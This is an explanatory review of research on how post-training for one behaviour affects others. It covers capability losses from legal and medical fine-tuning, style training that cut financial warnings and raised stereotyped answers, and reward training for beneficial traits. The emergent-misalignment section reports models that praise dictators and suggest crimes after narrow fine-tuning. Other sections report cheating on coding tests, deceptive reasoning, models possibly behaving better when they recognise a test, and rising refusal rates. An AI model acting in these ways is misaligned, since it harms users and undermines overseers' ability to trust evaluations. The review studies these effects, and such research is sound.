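| Instruction following | HOW | −13.5% | −2.9% | −2.1% |
| Coverage of the expected content | WILL | −14.1% | −18.5% | −0.9% |
| Length of answers | WILL | −35.8% | −39.3% | −3.4% |
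| Use of lists, tables and emoji | WILL | −41.3% | −46.5% | −6.9% |

In the CAN category, knowledge and skills scores fell by 4.3% for Llama and 11.3% for Gemma, mainly because of lower scores in mathematics and code. Llama's performance in other languages fell by 29.4%. In the HOW category, multi-turn consistency fell by 16.6% for Llama and 10.2% for Gemma. Qwen was the most stable family on most measures, but its performance in other languages also fell.

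DPO caused smaller losses than fine-tuning, and it reversed some of the damage when it followed fine-tuning. Llama's loss in instruction following shrank from 13.5% to 1.7%, and its coverage ended 4.8% above the original model's. Thede and colleagues repeated the comparison with the same amount of data, mix of fields and learning rate for both methods, to check that the method made the difference. Average losses were still between 2% and 3% with DPO, compared with up to 12.7% with fine-tuning. However, DPO made Llama 7.1% worse at refusing unsafe requests, and multilingual performance fell by about 9%. A smaller trial of reinforcement learning on legal data, with three mid-sized models, gave average losses of around 4%.

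After training on legal data, the multilingual robustness of the largest model, Qwen3-Next, with 80 billion parameters, fell by 16.4%. A developer could easily have missed this loss, because the model scored 0.4% higher on MMLU-Pro, a hard test of general knowledge, and 0.7% higher on IFEval. The training also seems to have had little effect on LegalBench, a public collection of legal tasks, where all three legal versions of the model scored within 1% of the original. It may have improved legal work that LegalBench does not cover, but without evidence of such a gain, this is a clearer example of a hidden loss than of a trade-off.

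The researchers point out that not every change in WILL is a loss. A law firm, for example, may prefer shorter answers without emoji. After fine-tuning, Gemma models attempted 54.9% fewer tasks from which the researchers had removed necessary information. CapTrack counts this as lower willingness to answer, but declining an incomplete task could be the better response. Losses in multilingual performance or multi-turn consistency are harder to defend.

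### Model size and attempts at prevention

Larger models did not consistently lose less. When Thede and colleagues grouped the results by model size, most measures showed no steady trend. The clearest exception was citing sources, where small models lost more. Several other losses, such as the drop in coverage, occurred mainly in small and medium models, so size may matter for particular abilities. The study provides limited evidence on this because it includes only two large models, from different families. It also reports losses as percentages of the starting score, which makes a model with a high starting score look more stable than a weaker one that loses the same number of points.

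The researchers also tried to prevent the losses in the mid-sized models. They replaced the legal data with an equal amount of general data from Tülu 3, which should have done less harm if specialisation was the problem. This helped some abilities and hurt others, with no overall advantage. Removing the general examples from the legal mixture also had mixed effects. Pretraining text had helped InstructGPT much more, but the general data in CapTrack consisted of instructions and answers, and the models had already been through their developers' own post-training, whose data the researchers did not have.

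Two other methods limit how far the model can change. Low-rank adaptation trains a small set of added parameters instead of the whole model. Merging averages the adapted model's parameters with the original's, which other researchers had already done to reduce the alignment tax. Both methods reduced the losses, but they also reduced the gain in legal performance. Other merging formulas and learning rates led to the same tradeoff.

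The paper describes this as a fundamental trade-off, but its comparison of training methods suggests otherwise. Across the seven models, DPO raised LegalBench scores by an average of 4.3%, compared with 2.3% for fine-tuning, and caused much smaller losses. The trade-off held when the researchers adjusted the strength of fine-tuning, but changing the training objective to DPO gave better average results on both measures.

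### When training only changes the style

Shorter answers were a side effect in CapTrack but the goal in Han (2026), *Off-Target Effects of Response-Style Alignment in a Korean 27B Language Model*. The starting model, Qwen3.8-27B, answered Korean prompts at great length and used bullet points in 97% of its responses. Han fine-tuned it on 519 prompts whose answers a program had rewritten in a short, plain style. Bullet points almost disappeared, and the median answer shrank from roughly 1,480 characters to 152. The training examples were not chosen to change safety, bias or compliance, but two behaviours in those areas changed.

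One was financial disclosure. Korean industry rules for investment advice require certain warnings, such as that customers may lose their principal. Han checked for these with two text-matching programs. Under the stricter program, the model gave 27.6% of the required warnings before style training and 6.1% after. Under the looser one, the share fell from 36.4% to 14.0%.

Most of this loss seems to come from shorter answers. When Han told both models to write about 100 or 200 characters, they gave the warnings at similar rates. At 400 and 800 characters, a gap of 3 to 5 points remained, compared with about 22 points when the models chose their own length. The style-trained model could therefore still give warnings. An important caveat, which Han acknowledges, is that the stored records do not confirm which model produced the answers in the disclosure tests.

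The other behaviour was bias on KoBBQ, a Korean test of social stereotypes. In 8,139 of its questions, the context is not enough to tell which person did something, so the correct answer is "unknown". The original model named someone in 18.6% of cases. Three models from separate style-training runs did so in 19.9%, 19.0% and 19.2%. This is weak evidence on its own, because only one of the three differed clearly from the original.

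As a control, Han trained three more models on the same prompts with the original long answers, and these named someone less often than the starting model, by an average of 1.5 points. The two groups did not overlap, and their averages differed by 2.3 points, with a 95% interval from 1.2 to 3.6. Something about the form of the answers therefore caused the increase, rather than fine-tuning itself, but Han could not find out what. Cutting the long answers short gave a result between the two groups. Three runs with short answers that kept their expressions of doubt gave changes of −0.6, +1.7 and −2.5 points, which vary too much to interpret.

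Han also asked whether the model had become more prejudiced or had merely started answering more often. If $A$ is the share of ambiguous questions it answers and $L$ is the share of those answers that follow the stereotype, the user sees a stereotyped answer at the rate $S=AL$. The change between two models is then exactly

$$\Delta S=L_0\,\Delta A+A_1\,\Delta L,$$

where $L_0$ belongs to the original model and $A_1$ to the trained one. In the first style run, $S$ rose by 1.24 points, of which 1.15 came from answering more often. The remainder does not show that the model's underlying preferences stayed the same, because the two models did not answer the same questions. Accuracy on questions with enough information rose slightly, from 88.2% to 89.8%, so there was no sign that the model had become worse at understanding them.

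Later training stages in the same project fixed these problems but caused new ones. Preference training against stereotypes lowered the rate of stereotyped answers from 17.2% to 6.7%, but the share of responses to ordinary prompts with stray non-Korean text rose from 4.9% to 20.7%, because of fragments of Chinese. Separate training on disclosure raised the rate of required warnings to 94.5% under the stricter program. When Han combined the two repairs, the order seemed to matter. With the stereotype training last, the model gave stereotyped answers to 2.7% of ambiguous questions and included 89.3% of the warnings. With the disclosure training last, the figures were 7.6% and 95.6%. There was only one run of each order, so chance differences between runs may explain part of the gap.

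### Why these cases do not give a rate

The share of benchmarks that fall depends on which tests the developers included. In InstructGPT, six of eight fell before the remedy and four of eight after it, while four of twelve fell in Qwen3. Three of InstructGPT's eight benchmarks measure answering questions about a text, and they fell together. If OpenAI had included only one of those three, the share before the remedy would have been four of six. With more tests of instruction following, Qwen3's later training would have looked almost free of losses.

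Publication bias is harder to correct. Researchers who look for a trade-off, such as a safety tax, and find none have less to publish. Even the evidence on a single dataset is mixed. The SafeChain paper reported that training on its dataset could improve reasoning on some benchmarks, whereas Huang and colleagues found losses on all three benchmarks they used. Publication bias can also favor studies that report broad gains from training on beneficial traits.

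Developers' reports describe the final training recipe, so they may leave out losses that the team noticed and fixed, and they will leave out losses that nobody tested for. Qwen3's table could therefore overstate or understate how often its developers encountered such losses.

The experimental studies also share a set-up that probably makes losses more likely. Each further trained a model that others had already trained, often on a small, narrow dataset and without the data behind the model's existing abilities. A developer who trains for all the abilities together can include examples of each and change the mixture when a score drops. The experimental models had at most 80 billion parameters, and none of the studies covers the strongest models of late 2026. It is uncertain how much size matters, given CapTrack's results, but a rate calculated from these experiments might not apply to the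 companies that build the strongest models.

A real estimate would require researchers to choose the training changes before seeing any results, run the same evaluations for every change, and use a fixed rule for what counts as a gain or a loss. CapTrack comes closest, because its main comparison uses the same tests for all 42 adapted models, regardless of how they turned out. But the models come from only two fields and a handful of training recipes, and the researchers kept the training seed fixed. At best, the study could give a rate for companies that adapt open models to law or medicine in a similar way.

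## When does training for one behaviour improve others too?

Training can also raise scores it did not target. In *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026) tested this at OpenAI by rewarding a model for traits such as truthfulness, fairness and openness to correction, then running 53 alignment evaluations built independently of the training data.

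### Rewarding beneficial traits

A language model wrote the training conversations from descriptions of one of 15 traits and one of 12 domains, combining them in a difficult situation. Each conversation had its own marking criteria. In one, a user has 50 minutes to make the status lights on 620 warehouse robots look brighter for an important visitor, and the change would require new firmware. To answer well, the assistant should look for a way to avoid the update, or else limit it to a few robots that are charging, prepare to reverse it, and admit the remaining risk.

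These conversations replaced 5% of the standard reinforcement learning data. The baseline model had the same starting point and amount of computing power, but trained only on standard data. On new conversations about the trained traits, the model trained with the replacement data scored 0.607, compared with 0.406 for the baseline.

The trait-trained model also beat the baseline on 44 of the 53 outside evaluations, which cover topics such as deception, health advice and reward hacking (exploiting a loophole in a task instead of doing it). The mean gain was 9.1 points. After a Benjamini-Hochberg correction, 30 gains and 3 losses were statistically significant. The paper does not name the three evaluations with significant losses, so readers cannot tell whether they have something in common, such as penalising excessive caution.

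Capability scores did not fall either.

| Evaluation | Baseline | Trait-trained | 95% interval for the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond (graduate science) | 71.5 | 76.2 | +2.2 to +7.1 |
| HMMT (competition mathematics) | 66.2 | 71.0 | −1.1 to +10.7 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | 23.4 | 30.5 | +4.8 to +9.4 |
| Instruction following | 16.4 | 17.6 | −3.5 to +5.9 |

Only the science and software gains are clearly larger than chance would explain, but none of the four tests shows an alignment tax.

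To find out whether the conversations or the rewards made the difference, the researchers trained another model on the same conversations but rewarded it for general helpfulness and following instructions. It did not improve significantly on any of ten representative evaluations, whereas the model rewarded for the traits improved on seven. The published error bars cover variation between answers but not between training runs, so an unusually poor baseline run could have produced gains on many tests at once. That is less likely because the helpfulness model scored about as well as the baseline.

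The trait-trained model refused more often, with refusals rising from 13.2% to 23.9% on the alignment evaluations and from 1.5% to 2.7% in everyday chats. Jagadeesh and colleagues therefore compared the two models on prompts that both had answered. The trait-trained model still scored higher on 19 of 20 evaluations, with an average gain of 0.11 on a scale from 0 to 1. The average gain was 0.20 on the seven evaluations that measure the trained traits themselves, but 0.06 on the other 13 and only 0.002 on a test of covert misbehaviour. Refusals do not explain the whole improvement, but they may explain most of it on some tests.

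### Health data and coding tests

Jagadeesh and colleagues used two further runs to try to rule out the simplest explanation for such broad gains, that the training and the tests covered the same subjects. For the first, they removed all health and science conversations from the trait data. The model still improved on health and mental health evaluations, including some that use marking criteria written by doctors.

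For the second, Jagadeesh and colleagues used only health conversations and tested the model on other subjects. It beat the baseline on 17 of 19 evaluations, with 14 significant gains, one significant loss and a mean gain of 11.3 points. The breadth of the improvement initially surprised them. On programming tasks that a model can pass only by cheating, the score for not cheating rose from 13.6% to 40.0%. The score for avoiding deception in the model's written reasoning rose from 59.5% to 66.3%. The score on a general test of misalignment rose from 84.0% to 87.7%, but that gain could be due to chance.

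Learning only about medicine would not be expected to stop a model from cheating at programming, so the two runs are evidence against overlap in subject matter, but not against overlap in behaviour. A health conversation that rewards admitting uncertainty and a coding test that penalises a faked result may both depend on honesty. The researchers accept this possibility as part of their hypothesis.

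The model might also have learned to recognise tests and behave better in them. Sixteen of the 53 evaluations use data from real users, which should look less like a test. The trait-trained model did better on 14 of these, but the mean gain was only 3.6 points. The mean gain across all 53 was 9.1 points, so the other 37 must have improved by about 11.5 points on average. The benefit therefore extends to realistic prompts, though it may be smaller there.

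### Is there a single alignment factor?

If one underlying quality determined how aligned a model is, a model that did well on one alignment evaluation would do well on all of them. Jagadeesh and colleagues checked this with 13 OpenAI models and 33 evaluations. For each pair of evaluations, they calculated the Spearman correlation, which measures how similarly the two rank the models. It is 1 if the rankings are identical, 0 if unrelated and −1 if reversed.

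The mean correlation was 0.107. When the researchers shuffled the scores at random, the mean fell between −0.019 and 0.029 in 95% of trials, so the observed correlation is hard to attribute to chance. They also used principal component analysis, in which the first component is the weighted combination of scores that captures the most variation between models. It captured 28.2% of the variation, compared with 15.3% to 20.8% for shuffled scores.

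Both results suggest a shared tendency, which also has some predictive value. The researchers left out one evaluation at a time, calculated the first component from the rest, and used it to predict how the models would rank on the missing one. The mean correlation between prediction and result was 0.288. After adjusting for general capability, it fell to 0.165 but remained above chance.

If a single factor explained alignment, scores on different evaluations would be much more strongly correlated. With an average correlation of 0.107, the ranking on one test accounts for only about 1% of the variation in the ranking on another. The first component leaves nearly 72% of the variation in scores unexplained. Even two tests of reward hacking, EvilGenie and School of Reward Hacks, were not strongly correlated. An average this low is also compatible with negative correlations between some pairs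 of evaluations, where models that do better on one tend to do worse on the other.

The shared tendency may not come from the models' internal workings. All 13 models come from one company, which could have worked on several kinds of misbehaviour between one model and the next. The scores would then have risen together without one behaviour affecting another. The training experiments are better evidence that one behaviour can influence another, because the researchers changed the reward and measured the result.

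### When bad behaviour spreads

Broad effects can also be harmful. In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests with answers that contained security flaws. The model then gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming, including praise for dictators and suggestions to commit crimes. They named this effect emergent misalignment. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) reports that the effect appeared in 20% of answers to eight selected questions, but in only 6% on a set of 48 questions fixed in advance. The effect largely disappeared when the training requests explained that the flawed code was for a security course.

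Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) showed in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* that training on code is not necessary for emergent misalignment. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on wrong answers in eight fields, including health, law and car maintenance, and every set caused broad misalignment. After training on bad car maintenance advice, the model suggested robbing a bank when asked for quick ways to make money. Training on correct answers in the same fields did not have this effect. Reinforcement learning that rewarded inaccurate answers also caused misalignment in many of the fields tested, even though the model received only a score and no examples of bad answers.

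The effect often fails to appear. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) reproduced it in GPT-4o but found it consistently in only 2 of 12 open models. It tended to appear after the model had nearly finished learning the narrow task, so stopping training earlier could often prevent it. *Alignment Forecasting* (Chen, Lee and colleagues, 2026) fine-tuned 17 models on 32 datasets, which ranged from harmless questions and answers to deliberately flawed advice. A given kind of misbehaviour rose significantly in only about 22% of the cases set aside for testing. The choice of dataset mattered more than the choice of model or the kind of misbehaviour.

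A single rate can also hide which behaviours changed. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, fine-tuned eight open models on 13 datasets and measured eight behaviours, including deception, discrimination and flattery. They left out test questions from the same field as the training data. If $r$ is the rate of a bad behaviour before training and $r'$ the rate after it, their measure is

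$$\Delta=\frac{r'-r}{1-r},$$

which is the rise as a share of the largest rise possible. Averaged over behaviours and datasets, it ranged from 0.565 for Ministral-3-14B to 0.001 for Qwen3.8-27B. Ministral's capability scores fell by 6.7 points, so some of its apparent misalignment may be plain error, and the fine-tuning method may have reached too little of the Qwen model to change it much. Models trained on good answers to the same prompts stayed near zero, which points to the bad answers as the cause.

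Domingues and colleagues also compared pairs of fine-tuned models with identical rates on the original eight questions. In 68% of these pairs, the models differed by more than 0.20 on at least one of the eight behaviours. Fine-tuning on insecure code produced an average rate of zero on the original questions, yet discrimination rose by 0.18 on the new measure. Bad behaviours tend to rise together, but not in fixed proportions, which again suggests several partly connected tendencies.

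### Why bad behaviour spreads

Researchers disagree about why narrow training changes other behaviours. According to the persona account, a model learns to imitate many kinds of character from its pretraining text, and narrow training on bad answers makes a malicious one more active. Wang and colleagues found a pattern in GPT-4o's internal activity that they named the toxic persona feature. Strengthening it made the original model misaligned, and weakening it reduced misalignment in the fine-tuned models. Training on just 200 harmless examples suppressed the misalignment caused by training on insecure code, as one might expect if the earlier training had switched characters instead of removing the original.

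Nadaf found a set of such directions in a model with 14 billion parameters before any harmful training. Blocking them throughout fine-tuning lowered the rate of misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero, while blocking the same number of random directions made no difference. But blocking them also prevented the model from learning the narrow bad behaviour, so there may have been nothing to generalise. The model also did not reproduce the benefit of the security-course explanation. Its misalignment rate was 1.8% to 5.2% after training on insecure code and 4.5% to 8.0% after training on the version framed as educational.

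Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, argue that misalignment spreads through ordinary generalisation from the training examples. They used the model's internal activity before fine-tuning to measure how similar each test prompt was to the training data. The more distant the prompt, the less harmful the answer tended to be after fine-tuning, with a mean Spearman correlation of −0.73 over 12 combinations of model and dataset. This figure somewhat overstates the link because it comes from the layer of each model where the link was strongest, but the pattern held across many layers. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, likewise found that a model's activity before fine-tuning could be used to predict which questions would get misaligned answers afterwards.

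Li and colleagues also changed the format of the training data while keeping its content, for example by rewriting bad medical advice as code. This reduced misalignment by 52.5% on average. When they told unmodified models to act evil, the models also gave harmful answers, but these had no consistent link to distance from the training data. Fine-tuning had therefore not simply given models the same general evil persona as the instruction.

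Another of their experiments is harder to explain by one shared persona. A model trained on bad medical advice gave misaligned answers 4.5% of the time. Removing the direction associated with its own misalignment lowered the rate to 1.3%, but removing the direction taken from a copy trained on insecure code raised it to 15.3%.

The two accounts are partly compatible. A persona could explain which behaviours appear together, and similarity to the training data could explain which prompts bring them out. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) offers evidence for both. Strengthening single persona features produced misalignment rates of up to 62%. Fine-tuning on human-written web documents about villains did not reliably cause misalignment, but fine-tuning on questions and answers based on the same content did. Descriptions of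 villains in the training data may therefore matter less than examples of the assistant behaving like them.

Beneficial training might make this kind of spread less likely. Jagadeesh and colleagues fine-tuned two models on bad medical advice, one of which had already been trained on beneficial traits. Health scores fell in both, but on a general misalignment test the trait-trained model lost 8 points and the comparison model lost 36. However, the comparison model had not been through any reinforcement learning, so standard reinforcement learning might have given the same protection.

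### When coding gains stay local

In other cases, even closely related skills do not improve together. Django, a web framework, accounts for 46% of the software problems in SWE-bench Verified. In *Don't Claim Benchmark-Oriented Optimization Improves General Coding Capability* (ICML 2026), Shibaev, Kudrevskaia and colleagues tested seven models that other groups had fine-tuned to solve such problems. The fine-tuning had raised the models' SWE-bench scores by 13 to 33 points.

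The researchers wrote three other tests based on Django's code, in which a model had to write a missing function from its description, complete a half-written one, or find and repair a broken one. They also used LiveCodeBench, a set of self-contained programming problems. Of the 28 scores from seven models on four tests, 18 were lower than the original model's and 10 were higher. Writing functions improved slightly in six of the seven models, but completion and repair each got worse in six. Each score comes from a single attempt per problem, and four of the models share one original model, so a lucky score for that model would make several others appear to have got worse.

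Shibaev and colleagues also fine-tuned two models on each Django task separately. The table shows the changes, in points, for the larger model, with 32 billion parameters.

| Trained on | Writing | Completion | Repair | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writing | +7.0 | −5.6 | −4.5 | −5.3 |
| Completion | +2.0 | +14.5 | −22.8 | −2.9 |
| Repair | +5.0 | −3.4 | +8.9 | −2.6 |

The score on the trained task rose all six times across both models, but 13 of the 18 scores on other tasks fell. Some of the worst losses came from answers in the wrong format. After training on completion, the smaller model's score for writing functions dropped from 52.9 to 19.8, which the researchers attribute to overfitting to the output format. However, most of the models built for SWE-bench followed the required formats, so format alone cannot explain why their gains did not transfer.

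The tests may have missed some real improvement. Models solve SWE-bench problems by searching through files and using tools over many steps, whereas the Django tests required a single answer and supplied the relevant code. Getting better at finding the right file would not raise a model's score on the Django tests. SWE-bench training did little for the four tasks in this study, but it might still help with other work that involves searching and using tools.

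### What decides how far an effect spreads

In the alignment studies, whether training had good or bad broad effects seems to have depended mainly on whether it reinforced good or bad conduct, and less on its subject. Rewarding honest, careful health advice reduced cheating in code, while training on bad advice about cars led to criminal suggestions about money. Rewarding general helpfulness in the same health conversations had no clear broad effect, and training on correct answers in the same fields as the bad advice did not cause misalignment.

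Whether the effect spreads seems to depend on how widely the learned behaviour applies. For example, admitting uncertainty is useful in medicine, science and programming, while completing a half-written function is useful for one kind of task and wrong for most others. Similarity of format also matters, as Li and colleagues found when they rewrote advice as code.

The surrounding data may be just as important. In OpenAI's study, 95% of the mixture was standard training data, which could have preserved other abilities, while Shibaev and colleagues fine-tuned on one task at a time. Nobody has yet compared narrow coding data with beneficial-trait data using the same model, method and surrounding data, so it is difficult to say how much of the contrast comes from the behaviour being trained and how much from the training setup.

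Forecasts from the training data alone are useful but imperfect. Chen, Lee and colleagues built a system in which a language model reads a dataset and rates how strongly and broadly it encourages misbehaviour. A simple statistical model combines these ratings with how common each failure is and how prone the model being trained already was to it. Given one case where misbehaviour rose and one where it did not, the system rated the first as riskier about 80% of the time.

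The broad gains suggest that alignment behaviours do not usually compete for limited capacity or have conflicting goals, two possible causes of whack-a-mole effects. If they did, a model of the same size should not have improved on 44 of 53 evaluations at once. Either cause could still explain the three significant losses, as well as any losses that appear only when scores are much closer to their limits.

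## Does the model lack the capacity to hold every behaviour?

A model could run short of capacity in three ways. Its parameters can store only a limited amount of information. It can also do only a limited amount of computation for each token it writes, so it may fail to use information it has stored. Finally, developers may restrict the update, for example by freezing the model and training a small set of added parameters. A larger model can store and compute more, but a restricted update may still be too small to hold everything the developers want to add.

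A model can store a lot of knowledge while doing relatively little calculation for each word fragment. In a mixture-of-experts model, only a few groups of parameters are active for each fragment. In *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2024) tested such models with 32 groups. The models used 8.8% of their parameters at a time but stored about three-quarters as much knowledge as ordinary models of the same total size.

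### How much a model can store

Allen-Zhu and Li measured storage by training models from scratch on biographies of invented people. They chose each person's birth date, university, employer and other details at random, which let them calculate how much information the facts contained. A university picked at random from a list of 300, for instance, contains $\log_2 300$, or about 8.2 bits. They then used each model's accuracy to calculate the minimum number of bits it must have stored. Models trained on each fact 1,000 times stored about 2 bits per parameter, whatever their size or shape. With 100 exposures, this fell to about 1 bit.

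Other methods give different figures. Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, trained models on random sequences, which contain no patterns to learn, and estimated 3.6 bits per parameter. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) uses the same approach and reports about 0.8. In all three studies, capacity grew roughly in proportion to the number of parameters. However, the models Morris and colleagues trained on random sequences had at most 7 million parameters, so applying their figure to a model a thousand times larger is an extrapolation.

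The capacity limit matters in practice for facts. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) cites an estimate that a model would need about a trillion parameters to memorise all of Wikidata, a large public database of facts, in 100 passes through the data. Post-training mostly teaches behaviour, which should take much less capacity.

### How much room post-training needs

At 2 bits per parameter, a model with 8 billion parameters can store 16 billion bits. Tülu 3's supervised fine-tuning used about 940,000 examples. If each one added 500 bits, they would need

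$$\frac{940{,}000\times500}{16{,}000{,}000{,}000}\approx 3\%$$

of the total. The figure of 500 bits is an assumption. Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret*, a study of small updates by an AI company, estimates that memorising training text takes at most about 1 bit per word fragment, so 500 bits would be enough to memorise an answer of 500 fragments word for word. Learning a general habit, such as refusing dangerous requests, should take far less than memorising every example of it. On the other hand, worked reasoning can run to thousands of fragments. At 5,000 bits per example, the same dataset would need 29% of the model's capacity. The estimate would also double if the model stored only 1 bit per parameter, as it might when it meets each example only a few times.

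Reinforcement learning needs even less capacity, according to Thinking Machines. A single reward at the end of each answer gives the model only about 1 bit of information. DeepSeek-R1-Zero, an early reasoning model, learned from 5.3 million answers, and 5.3 million bits would be 0.03% of the capacity of our 8-billion-parameter model. A lack of capacity therefore probably didn't cause Tülu 3's safety to decline during reinforcement learning, though interference could have.

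Pretraining may already have filled the model's capacity, so these percentages don't show that there is room to spare. Morris and colleagues mention a model with 8 billion parameters whose developers trained it on 15 trillion word fragments. At 1 bit per fragment, that is almost a thousand times what the model could store. In their experiments, models memorised individual examples until they ran out of room, then memorised less about each one and relied more on general patterns. In a full model, new material has to displace something. Developers might never notice if it displaced only the least useful 3%, but ordinary fine-tuning does not select what to displace by usefulness, so a small amount of new material could do a lot of harm through interference.

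A model can also seem full because of how its developers presented the data. Allen-Zhu and Li mixed useful biographies with seven times as much junk text. With 100 exposures to each useful fact, the model stored 20 times less useful knowledge than it did without the junk. With 1,000 exposures, the loss was only 1.3-fold. Putting a special marker in front of the useful text reduced the 20-fold loss to 2-fold without making the model larger. The model had stored less mostly because it failed to learn which text was worth storing, rather than because it lacked room.

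### What should happen as models grow

Suppose two behaviours need $a$ and $b$ bits, and a model with $N$ parameters can store $c$ bits in each. If developers train both behaviours together, the shortfall is

$$\max(0,\;a+b-cN).$$

Once the model is large enough for either behaviour alone, each added parameter reduces the shortfall, which disappears at $N=(a+b)/c$, or at a smaller $N$ if the two behaviours share some of what they require. So if limited capacity is the cause, the performance lost by training two behaviours together should shrink as models grow, given the same data and method.

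Comparing models of different sizes is a fair test of capacity only if developers train the behaviours together, because otherwise interference could cause the drop in performance. If the drop stays the same over a wide range of sizes, that is evidence against limited capacity. A drop that shrinks as models get larger does not prove that capacity was the limit, because larger models also learn more from each example and are better at working out what a prompt asks for.

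### Prompts and stories

In an early comparison of model sizes, Askell and colleagues (2021) tested models with between 13 million and 52 billion parameters. They began each task with a 4,600-word prompt containing 14 invented conversations with a polite, helpful and accurate assistant. On two programming tests, the prompt made small models much worse but improved the models with 13 and 52 billion parameters. On LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage, it caused a small loss that had no clear relation to model size.

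A prompt does not change any parameters, so it cannot push out stored knowledge. The programming result, which many people remember as a sign that large models have no alignment tax, is therefore not evidence about storage. The researchers suspect that the prompt confused the small models, which would be a limit on how those models handle long text. They also trained the models to behave as if the prompt were present, which does change the parameters. This training also produced a small loss on LAMBADA, with no clear trend across model sizes. Changes in the test's formatting affected scores far more than either method did.

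*LLMs Exhibit Significantly Lower Uncertainty in Creative Writing Than Professional Writers* (Sui, 2026) provides more recent evidence, from fiction. Sui gave 28 models the openings of published stories and had them write the next sentence. Each model then scored its own sentence and the human author's, with less probable words giving a higher score. A ratio of 2 means that the human sentence scored twice as high as the model's. Post-training usually raised this ratio, and Sui calls the increase an alignment tax. These are the results for stories from *The New Yorker*, with the increase calculated from the ratios before and after post-training.

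| Family | Parameters | Base model | After post-training | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 | 7 billion | 2.18 | 3.01 | 38% |
| OLMo 2 | 13 billion | 2.19 | 2.48 | 13% |
| OLMo 2 | 32 billion | 2.15 | 2.32 | 8% |
| OLMo 3 | 7 billion | 2.20 | 3.30 | 50% |
| OLMo 3 | 32 billion | 2.15 | 2.99 | 39% |
| Gemma 3 | 4 billion | 2.21 | 3.90 | 76% |
| Gemma 3 | 12 billion | 2.15 | 3.29 | 53% |
| Gemma 3 | 27 billion | 2.33 | 3.60 | 55% |

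In all three families, the increase was smaller in the largest model than in the smallest. The pattern in OLMo 2 fits the limited-capacity explanation. Gemma 3 did not improve between 12 and 27 billion parameters, and the larger OLMo 3 model comes from a later release, 3.1, so its post-training may have differed too.

The scoring method is a more serious problem, because each model scored its own writing, and a model naturally gives its own writing low surprise scores. When Sui had a separate Llama model score the sentences from four post-trained models, the ratios fell to between 1.02 and 1.16. Two of the four were the Gemma models with 4 and 12 billion parameters. Their own scores on the *New Yorker* stories had suggested a large difference between them, but the Llama model scored their sentences as equally surprising. This suggests that part of the trend comes from self-scoring, but it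 does not settle whether the tax shrinks, because Sui did not rescore the base models.

Sui relies more on measures of how closely a sentence follows from the preceding story, and these give conflicting results on how model size affects the tax. In OLMo 3, the tax grew from 0.04 in the smaller model to 0.47 in the larger one on one of these measures, taken at points where the story could go many ways. Llama 3.1, with only 8 billion parameters, had almost no tax on the measure in the table. So a small model can avoid this tax, at least by that measure, though Llama's pretraining differed from OLMo's.

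The study also compared two versions of Phi-4 that had received different amounts of reasoning training and found almost no difference. This does not rule out a limit on calculation, because the models had to write the next sentence immediately, at the same length as the author's, and so had no chance to reason first. Whether more calculation per answer would reduce the tax is still unknown.

### Several languages in one model

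Languages provide a cleaner test, because researchers can train the same model on them together or one after another. In *Continual Learning Under Language Shift*, Gogoulou, Lesort and colleagues (2023) trained models on English, Danish, Icelandic and Norwegian text. They measured loss, the average prediction error on new text, so lower is better. When loss rises by 1, the probability the model gives to the correct next fragment of text falls by a factor of about 2.7 on average. The table compares models trained on one language with a model trained on all four together.

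| Language | 126 million parameters, alone | 126 million, together | 1.3 billion, alone | 1.3 billion, together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Danish | 2.60 | 2.84 | 2.20 | 2.26 |
| Norwegian | 3.11 | 3.29 | 2.57 | 2.61 |
| Icelandic | 2.55 | 2.69 | 2.14 | 2.05 |

In the small model, sharing parameters with other languages raised the loss by 0.24 for Danish, 0.18 for Norwegian and 0.14 for Icelandic. In the large model, sharing raised the loss by only 0.06 for Danish and 0.04 for Norwegian, and lowered it by 0.09 for Icelandic. This is the best evidence here that limited capacity can make abilities compete, and that more parameters reduce the competition.

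The comparison is imperfect because the model trained on all four languages had only three times as many training steps as each single-language model, so it may have seen less of each language. Larger models might cope better with less text, which would also shrink the loss in performance. English improved in the shared model at both sizes, probably because the Danish and Norwegian data contained some English.

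Training on one language after another gave a very different result. When the researchers trained the English models on Icelandic, English loss rose by 0.98 in the small model and 1.10 in the large one. They had expected larger models to forget less, but forgetting barely changed with size in most of their comparisons. The choice of language mattered much more. Training on Danish instead lowered English loss by 0.28 in the small model and 0.22 in the large one.

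Limited capacity cannot explain why training on Icelandic made the large model worse at English. After learning English and then Icelandic, the model had a loss of 3.89 on English and 2.26 on Icelandic. A model of the same size that learned all four languages together had losses of 2.22 and 2.05, so a model of this size has enough capacity to do better on both languages while learning two more. The jointly trained model had 50% more training steps, but that probably doesn't explain the difference, because the other model's English loss was only 2.79 before it started on Icelandic.

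Many losses in post-training resemble the second experiment more than the first, since developers usually add new behaviours to a model that has already learned others. CapTrack, the study of models adapted to law and medicine, also found no consistent benefit from size. But the language models had at most 1.3 billion parameters, and it is uncertain whether a model a thousand times larger would forget as much.

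### Did better data remove the tax?

Amin (2026), in *Lying Is Just a Phase*, reports that a trade-off in an earlier generation of Qwen models disappeared in Qwen3 models of similar size, which would count strongly against limited capacity as the cause. The paper compares 63 base models from 16 families on HellaSwag, a commonsense test, and TruthfulQA, the test of common misconceptions. Among the smaller models in many families, TruthfulQA scores fell with size while HellaSwag scores rose. Among the larger models, both rose together. Amin attributes the fall in TruthfulQA scores to an alignment tax and argues that careful data selection eliminated it in Qwen3.

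The evidence does not support this conclusion. These are base models, so alignment training cannot have lowered their scores. The comparison is between models of different sizes, not between one model before and after a change in training. TruthfulQA was also designed so that larger models would do worse, which could produce the falling scores even if common sense and truthfulness did not compete.

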